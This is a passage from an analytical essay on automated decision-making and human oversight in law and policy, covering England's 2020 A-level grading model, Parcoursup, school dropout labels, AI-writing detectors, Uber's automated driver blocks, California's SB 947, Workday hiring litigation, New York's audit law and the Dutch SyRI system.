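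Another objection is that some patients care more about who decides than about getting the decision they would have made. A woman may want her husband to choose, knowing that he might choose differently. If the hospital follows the predictor over his objection, it could give her the treatment she would have preferred and still override her choice of who decides. People could settle this while they are well by naming a relative, allowing or forbidding the use of a predictor, and saying which should prevail if the two disagree. Without permission to use a predictor, a hospital could show the estimate to the relative as one piece of evidence, preferably after the relative has described the patient in their own words.

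A doctor's signature adds little when an AI predicts what a patient would want. The doctor can confirm that the patient is unable to decide, that the prognosis is correct and that nobody has overlooked a written instruction, but medical training gives her no special knowledge of whether a particular patient would accept life on a ventilator. A signature protects patients best in decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where the question is medical and the doctor can examine the patient before reading the AI's advice. In insurance decisions, it protects patients only if the doctor who signs has read the file and loses nothing by approving the claim.

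## Education: grades, admission and predictions about students

A treating doctor can examine the patient before deciding whether to accept a system's advice. In England in 2020, teachers knew the students being graded, but they gave their views before the software ran and could not change the grades it produced.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

A levels are the exams that many English students take at 18, and most university offers depend on the results. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to have grades calculated instead and to keep the national results close to those of earlier years. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students.

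The teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that they would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the teachers' rankings of students more, because research suggests that people compare students more accurately than they predict grades.

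The model began with the school's record in the subject, usually over three years. It then adjusted that record for any difference between this year's class and earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. For each grade, it calculated

P = c + r(q − p)

where P is the predicted share of the class with that grade or better, and c is the share of the school's past students who achieved it. The terms q and p are the shares that national data would predict from the GCSE results of this year's class and of the past classes, and r reflects how many students have a usable GCSE record. In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of past students got an A*, q is 6.5%, p is 5.2% and r is 0.89, so P is about 7.9%. In a class of 35, that makes 2.8 students. The three whom the teachers ranked highest therefore get an A*, the next five get an A, and so on down to the 35th, who fails.

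The teachers may have expected that last student to pass, but in a class this large their prediction had no effect, because the model used their ranking of the students and not the grades they predicted. Exam boards could still change the grades of students near a grade boundary to bring the national results into line.

The same arithmetic could limit the grade of a strong student at a weak school. Suppose a school has had no A or A* in a subject for three years, although its students had average GCSE results. This year's class has 29 students with average results and one with outstanding results. In Ofqual's example figures, 36.1% of students with GCSEs like hers get an A*, compared with 0.5% of average students. She adds about 0.36 of an A* to the class's prediction, which rounds to zero. Even if her teachers predict an A* and rank her first, she gets an A, unless the national adjustment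 raises her grade. If the class had two students like her, it would get one A*, which would go to the one the teachers ranked higher.

When students received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. The model had lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and had raised only 2.2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's prediction, but one grade can be enough to lose a university place.

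Very small classes kept their teachers' generous grades, because no statistical model could handle them reliably, and slightly larger classes got a mixture of teachers' grades and the model's. Small classes are common in private schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that private schools would have gained even more from teachers' grades alone, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). This is a fair defence of the model compared with using only teachers' grades, but it was little comfort to college students who could see that very small classes were exempt from the model.

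### Teachers at the start, appeals at the end

In its privacy statement, Ofqual (2020) argued that the grades were not "solely automated" under Article 22 of the GDPR, because teachers supplied grades and rankings and exam-board officers signed off the results. It added that the model used no artificial intelligence. The data protection regulator repeated Ofqual's position in a statement reported by Computer Weekly and said it would keep monitoring the situation.

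Ofqual's argument is weak for the larger classes. The teachers' ranking was a real human judgment and mattered a great deal, but it only put students in order. The formula determined how many students would get each grade. A teacher who saw that it had capped the grade of the school's best student in years could not override it. The officers could reject results, but they mainly checked whole subjects and, where appropriate, schools. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found limited human review of individual results before their release, and says the quality checks should have included cases far from the teacher's prediction.

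Such a check was probably feasible. About 25,000 A-level results fell by two or more grades. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken about 12,500 hours, or four weeks' work for 80 people. Reviewers would have needed mock exams and coursework from the schools, and running the model took up part of the two months between the teachers' deadline and results day. But Ofqual did have a way to find likely mistakes. Taylor told MPs that one warning sign was a school with generally modest predictions that placed one student far above the rest. Ofqual had been planning to use such signs to tell students on results day that they probably had a good case for an appeal.

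In a written statement to the same committee, Ofqual (2020) estimated that the problem of bright students at low-achieving schools affected about 0.2% of grades. It could not tell in advance which of those grades to change, so it left them to appeals. But according to Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020), students could not appeal against their school's judgment, because nobody was better placed than their teachers to judge their likely grades. Ofqual gave this reason even though it had already replaced the teachers' grades. Only the school could appeal, for example by showing that its past results were a poor guide to that year's class, so students depended on their teachers to act for them.

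Even a perfect appeals process would have left a deeper problem, which Taylor explained with an example. Take 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day and get a B. The model had to produce those 200 Bs without an exam, so it gave them to the students lowest in the rankings. Nobody can show that any particular student would have got an A, but each could reasonably say that an A was the likely result. The students lost the chance to settle the matter by sitting the exam, which seems to be the best reason to call the model's grading pre-emption. Taylor similarly concluded that people will not trust a grading process in which they cannot affect their own result through a fair test.

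The government tried to widen appeals by letting students rely on mock exams. Ofqual published rules for this on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them that night, after the education secretary objected. By then Ofqual's board feared that most students would end up with their teacher's grade anyway, while a few without suitable mocks would not, and that some would lose their university places because of the delay. Two days later the teachers' grades replaced the calculated ones, except where the calculated grade was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland dropped similar models. The return to teachers' grades helped the student at the weak school, but it also kept the generous grades the model was meant to correct, and the next year's applicants had to compete with students who held them.

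### Parcoursup's committees

In France, school leavers apply for most first-year university courses through a national platform, Parcoursup. For each course with more applicants than places, a committee ranks the applicants and the platform sends out offers in that order. The higher education ministry also gives committees a tool that ranks applications automatically. The ministry's training slides (MESRI, 2018) describe the tool as a servant of the committee and treat choosing its settings as part of the committee's teaching work.

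Suppose a course has 100 places and 2,000 applicants. Spending five minutes on each file would take 167 hours. If the committee instead decides how much each school mark should count, lets the tool rank everyone, and reads only the 300 files closest to the cut-off, the reading takes 25 hours. An applicant ranked 1,500th misses out because of weights that teachers chose, but perhaps none of them has read her letter explaining why her marks fell the year her father was ill. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government says that a committee examines every file before ranking it. Outsiders have had trouble checking this. AEF info's *la Cour des comptes recommande de rendre publics les critères de sélection* (2020) reports that France's audit court called the way the committees worked "nébuleux" (hazy), and that not all committees used the tool.

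A students' union challenged the part of the law that kept the committees' methods from the public. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld the law on condition that each institution publish, once admissions are over, the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. The court accepted that secrecy protects the committees' independence, and noted that refused applicants can ask for the criteria and the reasons in their own case. It also held that an institution cannot base its decision exclusively on an algorithm, because the committee and then the head of the institution must assess the merits of the applications.

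A decree of February 2021 made this report compulsory, and courses now publish more than 11,000 a year, according to another reply from the Assemblée nationale. The reports help next year's applicants more than this year's, who have already chosen where to apply. They also do not have to state how many applicants the committee moved after the tool had ranked them, which would be the most useful figure. If a committee changed only three places out of 2,000, either it had chosen excellent settings for the tool or its members had read very little of the applications. News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024) reports that in March 2024 Gilles Roussel, who chaired Parcoursup's ethics committee, was still asking for clearer ranking criteria. He said that many improvements were possible but that nobody was making them.

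### A label that follows a student

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System uses school records to predict whether a middle-school student will graduate on time, and labels the student as low, moderate or high risk so that the school can offer help. The system doesn't refuse students anything, but it can pre-empt their choices in a softer way, because the label can change what teachers expect of a student years before she decides whether to stay in school.

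In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly ten years of data to test whether the labels helped. They compared students just on either side of the line between two labels. If the line is at 78, students who score 77 and 79 are almost alike, so a clear difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label. The system ranked students accurately by risk. The label may have raised graduation by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. Their method also gives little evidence about students far from the line, including those at the highest risk.

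Directing help to whole schools would have worked about as well as using individual scores, because students' chances depended so heavily on their school and district. It would also spare individual students the label.

A student labelled "high risk" may still be likely to graduate on time. The Markup, an American news site, reported in 2023 that nearly three quarters of the students whom an early warning system had flagged as unlikely to graduate on time did so, and that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students. A false alarm that leads to free tutoring wastes a little money and may help the student, but one that leads a teacher to steer the student away from advanced maths closes off courses and careers, with no record that anyone decided to do so.

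A teacher also can't tell from the label what to do next. She can respond to frequent absence by asking what is keeping the student at home, but she can't change family income, which the system also used. Her most useful response to a label is probably to talk to the student and find out whether anything is wrong. Schools could make the labels safer to use by showing them to counsellors, who arrange support, and hiding them from the teachers who grade students or recommend courses.

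### Essays graded by machine

Essay-scoring software is trained on essays that people have already marked, and predicts the score a human marker would give. Texas began using it widely for state tests in December 2023. According to the Texas Tribune (2024), the state's software was trained on 3,000 answers that people had each scored twice, and humans would rescore about a quarter of students' test answers, including those for which the software's confidence was low. Unusual essays are hard for such a system to score, because an original argument may be unlike any of the answers used to train it.

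In Massachusetts, a teacher found a scoring fault that human checkers had missed. NBC10 Boston reported in 2025 that software had given wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the state's school tests. People were rereading about 10% of the machine-scored essays. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores, enough to reveal a pattern if someone was looking for one. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem when she read her own pupils' essays over the summer and the scores made no sense to her. The contractor then rescored the essays. Like the call workers in Allegheny County, she could check the scores against other evidence, in her case the essays and her knowledge of how those children wrote.

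### Accused by a detector

AI-writing detectors estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a text, partly from how predictable its wording is. A plagiarism checker shows a lecturer the source that a student seems to have copied, so the lecturer can compare the two. A detector gives a percentage, sometimes with highlighted sentences, and the lecturer has no original to compare with the student's text.

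ABC News reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Staff had relied on Turnitin's AI detector, sometimes with no other evidence, and asked students to prove their innocence with notes and internet search histories. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", and she believes she missed out on a graduate job because of it. The university called the figures substantially overstated, but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of the referrals. It said it dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, and it stopped using the tool in March 2025.

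Humans did decide these cases, and many students were cleared. But the accusation itself did much of the harm, and it began with a number that the accuser could not check. Vanderbilt University switched off the same detector in 2023 after calculating how many students it might wrongly accuse. Turnitin had put its rate of false accusations at about 1%, and Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so around 750 students might have faced a false charge. Some groups may be at greater risk. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran 91 essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged 61% of them on average. Those detectors are now old, and Turnitin's was not among them, but simple vocabulary still makes text predictable, which detectors can mistake for a sign of AI writing.

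A lecturer who suspects that a student didn't write an essay can get better evidence by looking at earlier drafts or asking the student to spend ten minutes explaining it. A student who wrote the essay can usually say why she chose an example. The conversation also lets her respond before anyone files a charge, though a nervous student may struggle to explain good work.

### What the AI Act lists, and what a student can do

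The AI Act treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The duties for these uses start in December 2027. Parcoursup's ranking tool and essay-scoring software fall within these descriptions if they count as AI. Ofqual denied that its own model counted as AI, and *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) warns that organisations may use a narrow reading of the definition to escape the Act. It advises equality bodies to apply the Act regardless of the technique behind a system.

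It is unclear whether the list covers detectors. An essay written at home over three weeks is hardly a "test", but a university that lowers a mark because of a detector's result may be using the detector to evaluate learning. The list covers a dropout-risk label if a school uses it to decide which level of education suits a student, but perhaps not if the school uses it only to offer tutoring.

Many of the people these systems assess are under 18. Under the GDPR's preamble, significant automated decisions should not concern a child, but Article 22 contains no such ban. Children also depend on adults to complain for them, and those adults may work for the school that made the decision. Pupils have fewer alternatives than borrowers, who can try another bank if one refuses them. A pupil can rarely change schools to avoid a piece of software, and there is no alternative provider for a state test.

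Delay is usually the biggest problem for a student who appeals. English universities fill their places within days of the A-level results, and courses start a few weeks later, so a successful appeal in October may bring only the offer of a place next year. Faster appeals would help, and so would postponing the consequences, for example by holding a place until the appeal is over or leaving an unproven accusation off a transcript. In 2020 Ofqual urged universities to be flexible, but it could not make them keep places open.

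## Employment: hiring, discipline and dismissal

Uber drivers get their passengers through an account in the company's app, so software can cut off their income in seconds by blocking the account. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over such blocks, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR.

### How the app blocked drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, according to the Dutch authority. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the signs of fraud included taking needless detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, published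 these findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Both signals can mislead. A driver may take a detour because a road is closed. Ratings depend on a few unhappy passengers, because most people give five stars. If the cut-off is an average of 4.6, a driver with 90 five-star ratings and 10 one-star ratings is exactly on it, and changing one more rating from five stars to one lowers the average to 4.56. Someone who read the comments might find that the eleven passengers who gave one star had complained about the price, which the driver does not set, or about the driver's accent.

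The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, the organisation lodged a collective complaint in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's main European office is in Amsterdam. Before deciding on the blocks, it fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

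The Dutch data protection authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in both kinds of block for low ratings. A blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money through Uber, so the effect was significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. As a result, drivers could not properly understand or challenge them, a spokesman said in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations* (Newman, 2026).

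Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human reviewed such cases before any permanent block, and that it had never automated permanent blocks. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one kind of block in one year and leaves out temporary suspensions, which were probably far more common. Even a short suspension can be serious for a driver with a car payment due that week.

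The dispute over permanent blocks is a question of fact, which Uber could settle in its favour with records of who reviewed each driver and what they looked at. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. Rijo calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%. A court could reduce the fine and still agree that Uber broke the law. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a lawsuit to seek compensation.

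### The risk team in Krakow

Uber had already argued in another case that people reviewed its permanent blocks for fraud. That case concerned four drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the argument for three of them. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said the team's instructions required them to analyse other facts besides the software's signal.

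The court found that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the three decisions, and saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. Uber had not shown that the Krakow team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court also had no examples or figures of drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to block them permanently. TaxiPoint, a British trade publication, adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

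The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the dismissal, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview is good evidence of that involvement because it lets a driver explain a detour that looks like fraud in the data, but it is not proof, since a manager can hold a brief call after she has already decided.

The ruling depended on what Uber could prove. If the team in Krakow had studied each file carefully but kept no records, Uber would probably still have lost. This is sensible, because only the company can keep those records, and a driver cannot prove what happened in an office in another country.

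The three drivers also won the right to information about how the software had assessed them. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, notes that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers, and that it owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, which backed the case, Uber had supplied more detail only about the human review and had explained nothing about the profiling, the factors or the logic behind the dismissals. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to avoid revealing its business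 model.

### A human being must take the decision

Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike the GDPR, Article 10 has no exceptions for contracts or explicit consent. It protects self-employed drivers as well as employees. It sets no minimum length for a suspension, so Uber could not defend its fraud suspensions on the ground that they were brief.

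Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The AI Act also requires overseers to have authority, but it does not specifically protect employees who use it.

The directive also requires the platform to give the driver written reasons by the day a block takes effect, and to name a contact person with whom the driver can discuss the facts. If the driver asks for a review, the platform must send a properly reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it.

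Two weeks is still a long time to go without earnings. The directive also doesn't define when a human being has taken a decision. If an employee in Krakow confirmed whatever the software proposed, a platform could claim that a human being had decided. The rules on competence and authority and the Amsterdam ruling count against that reading, but national courts will have to settle the question.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, because directives bind governments, not companies. The driver can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies throughout the EU, and may be able to claim damages from the state. The European Commission can also take the government to court, but that gives little immediate help to a driver whose account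 is blocked.

### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The Act covers discipline and dismissal, and employers' duties depend on how heavily they rely on software. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state has such a ban. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the output was only a minor factor, the employer does not have to corroborate it or notify the worker. The act does not define "solely" or "primarily", so employers will at first decide for themselves what the terms mean.

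To corroborate a decision, the human may use the data behind the output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the human cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

The word "or" affects how much a manager must check. Suppose a conveyor belt breaks down, leaving a warehouse worker with nothing to scan. Her scanner shows 40 minutes without activity, and software recommends dismissing her for idleness. A manager who corroborates the recommendation with the scanner's log will find the same 40 minutes and confirm it. A manager who asks her supervisor will learn about the breakdown. Both managers seem to have done what the act requires, although the first might still have to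 reject the output if he realised that it was incomplete. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, files and interviews. That is wise advice, but it is stricter than the act, which only lists these as things the human may use.

An earlier draft would have closed this gap. It required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a bill analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The draft also barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input for decisions about workers. The final act contains neither rule. It lists relevant online customer reviews among the evidence a reviewer may consider, so an employer could corroborate a low rating with the same reviews that produced it.

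Amazon's warehouses show why the reviewer's evidence matters. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post critical of the act, describes a 2018 letter by a lawyer for Amazon about a warehouse in Baltimore. According to the letter, the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon had dismissed about 300 of some 2,500 full-time workers there for inefficiency in little over a year. It denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process, but the post does not show how often they did so or what they looked at. SB 947 improves on this by requiring a human to confirm a decision before the employer can use it, whereas Amazon's dismissals may have gone ahead unless a supervisor intervened.

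The dismissed worker gets a written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. She might learn about the 40 minutes from this description and explain the conveyor to the contact person the notice must name, but the act doesn't require the employer to reconsider. An earlier version would have given her a copy of the last 12 months of data, which is easier to check than the employer's description.

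Workers cannot sue under the act. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it. Each violation carries a $500 penalty, and other remedies can include punitive damages in court. Once the enforcers show that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. As in Amsterdam, an employer without records would struggle to prove either if the case got that far.

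SB 947 probably does not protect Uber drivers in California. Earlier drafts covered "workers" and the "deactivation" of their accounts, but the duties in the final version protect only employees. Proposition 22, which California's voters passed in 2020, classes most app drivers as independent contractors. The word "deactivation" still appears in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by mistake.

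### Why Newsom vetoed the first version

Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. It would also have banned dismissal by software alone and required a human to be involved when an employer relied primarily on software. The main difference was notice. SB 7 would have made employers tell people in advance whenever they used AI in hiring or other employment decisions, according to *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, a guide by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. SB 947 requires notice only afterwards, and only for discipline and dismissal.

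In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, Newsom shared the concern about unregulated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the restrictions were too broad and that the bill did not directly address misuse. His objection to the notification requirements has some merit, because a shop that used software to suggest shifts might have had to send notices about it.

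But advance notice is more useful to the warehouse worker than notice after her dismissal. If she knows that the system counts minutes without a scan, she can report the broken conveyor at once or photograph it. If she finds out weeks later, the supervisor may have forgotten the breakdown. A narrower bill could have required advance notice only for systems that employers use to discipline or dismiss people. That would have answered Newsom's objection about innocuous tools and kept the notices that matter most to workers.

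The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed SB 947, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Chamber might have objected more strongly if the act had kept SB 7's rules on hiring, where software handles far more decisions than in dismissal.

### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants in the United States have therefore turned to older laws against discrimination. The best-known case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

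The timing suggests that nobody read that application, but doesn't show that the software discriminated. The employer may have set a simple rule, such as rejecting everyone without a particular licence. Workday denies discriminating and argues that its customers control the hiring process and make the decisions.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company acts as employers' agent when they delegate the task of rejecting candidates to it. If that theory holds, a supplier cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the employer. The EU's highest court used similar reasoning when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim about age discrimination. Workday had told the court that employers used its tools to reject 1.1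 billion applications in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software treats older people unfairly, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group once the evidence has been gathered.

A lawsuit of this kind can examine differences in results between groups, which a human reviewer usually cannot see. Suppose a tool recommends 30% of younger applicants and 24% of equally qualified older ones. Among 1,000 older applicants, the tool recommends 60 fewer than it would at the younger group's rate. A recruiter who opens a single file will find an ordinary rejection with a plausible explanation, and she may follow the tool, as most people did in the hiring experiment with simulated AI advice. Applicants cannot compare the two groups' results unless a court orders the company to hand over the data.

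### New York's missing audits

New York City has tried to make employers publish such comparisons without a lawsuit. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. Before using one, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias. The employer must then post a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance, but the law does not require a person to review the tool's output.

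The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may keep using the tool, although other laws forbid discrimination. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not cover Mobley's claim about age.

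In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the law doesn't cover. The title refers to this uncertainty, since an outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer was exempt or ignoring the law.

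The difficulty comes from the law's definition, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things, and if they decide they don't, they need not publish their reasons.

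Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and experience and an interview 35% each. The tool appears to fall outside the law because its score has less weight than either of the other criteria. But if interviewers give everyone between 60 and 70 points out of 100, and the marks for experience are equally close, each of these criteria can change a candidate's total by at most 3.5 points. If the software's scores range from 0 to 100, they can change it by 30, so the software will decide most of the ranking.

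California's SB 947 defines an automated system in almost the same way, but leaves out the word "substantially". The act's use of "primarily" could cause a similar problem, but an employer under investigation in California has to prove how it used the software, which New York does not require. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that active enforcement would have made some difference even without such a rule. The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

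### Scale, consistency and cost

Employers' case for automation is strongest in hiring, because they receive so many applications. Reading 1.1 billion rejected applications for three minutes each would take 55 million hours, the work of about 6,800 full-time recruiters over four and a half years. Spread across the more than 11,000 customers that Workday had in 2025, that is less than one extra recruiter each on average, though some customers receive far more applications than others and not all of them use the company's hiring software. Human reading on this scale would be possible, though employers sometimes suggest otherwise. It would also be expensive, and an employer could reasonably prefer to have people read only the applications for which its software's assessment is uncertain.

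The number of cases is a poor reason to automate dismissals. If Uber had spent half a working day reviewing each of the 126 drivers it deactivated for low ratings in 2021, the reviews would have taken about 500 hours, or roughly three months' work for one person. Suspected fraud is harder to leave to human review, because a driver who is cheating passengers can continue until someone reviews the case. But software could withhold the disputed fare and leave the account open, which would limit the company's loss without taking away the driver's whole income. A stolen account needs a faster response, and under the new European rules a platform that operates all night will have to keep someone on duty to respond.

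The cost of reviewing dismissals also looks modest beside SB 947's penalties. If a warehouse dismisses 300 people a year, as in Baltimore, and a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $36,000 a year. If the employer skips them and each dismissal counts as one violation, the basic penalties come to $150,000. An employer that considered only money would expect to save by skipping the reviews if it put its chance of being caught below 24%. Since the workers can't sue, that chance depends on how many investigators the state employs. Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer whom SmarterArticles quotes from the *Guardian*, complained of "10 hoops" for each tool. That would mean a lot of paperwork for an employer with dozens of tools, but only for those it primarily relies on to discipline or dismiss people.

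Consistency is a better argument than cost for automating discipline. Two supervisors may treat the same 40 minutes of idleness differently, and one of them may be harsher on workers she dislikes. Software applies the same rule to everybody, but this means that a flaw in the rule affects everybody too. If the rule doesn't account for broken conveyors, for example, every worker on the line will be wrongly blamed for being idle. An employer can keep most of the benefit by letting the software flag cases under a uniform rule and having a person find out what happened in each, so that the outcomes depend on the facts.

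Consistency does more harm in hiring when many employers buy the same product. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of an interview at each of 100 companies whose recruiters judge independently. The chance of getting at least one interview is over 99%. If all 100 companies use one tool with the same settings, and it misreads something in the applicant's CV, the applicant may get none. Employers who use Workday choose many of their own criteria, so real decisions will fall between these extremes. But applying to another company won't help a misjudged applicant if that company's software makes the same mistake.

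## Private life: credit, family, state surveillance and personal AI agents

In private life, software assesses some people who, unlike job applicants, have not asked to be assessed. Some newer software also acts on its user's behalf. In Europe, the broadest legal protection against both practices comes from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence.

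Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects personal choices as well as private information. In its guide to the article, the European Court of Human Rights describes a sphere in which people can freely develop their personality, and treats personal autonomy as an important principle in interpreting the right. Article 8 therefore protects a person's freedom to decide whom to live with, as well as their interest in keeping that decision private. It doesn't cover some activities, such as keeping a dog or hunting with hounds.

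A public authority may interfere with private life if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as public safety or the country's economic wellbeing. The process must be fair and involve the person concerned. Governments must also protect people's privacy from one another, so a tenant whose landlord invades her privacy can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that her country's law failed to protect her, although she can't bring a case there against the landlord.

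### The Dutch fraud-detection system

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for finding possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind it under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how the system worked.

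Public bodies such as a municipality and the tax authority asked the minister for social affairs to run a project, usually in one neighbourhood. They could supply 17 categories of data, including people's housing, debts, benefits, education and pensions. An agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and marked anyone above a cut-off. The agency then restored those people's names. Analysts at the labour inspectorate reviewed their data, removed false alarms and decided who deserved investigation. The minister sent a risk report on each person they selected to the bodies that had asked for the project.

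Analysts checked the output, and investigators then looked into the case before anyone lost a benefit. The government pointed out that a report could not be the sole basis for a penalty, but the court still found the safeguards insufficient.

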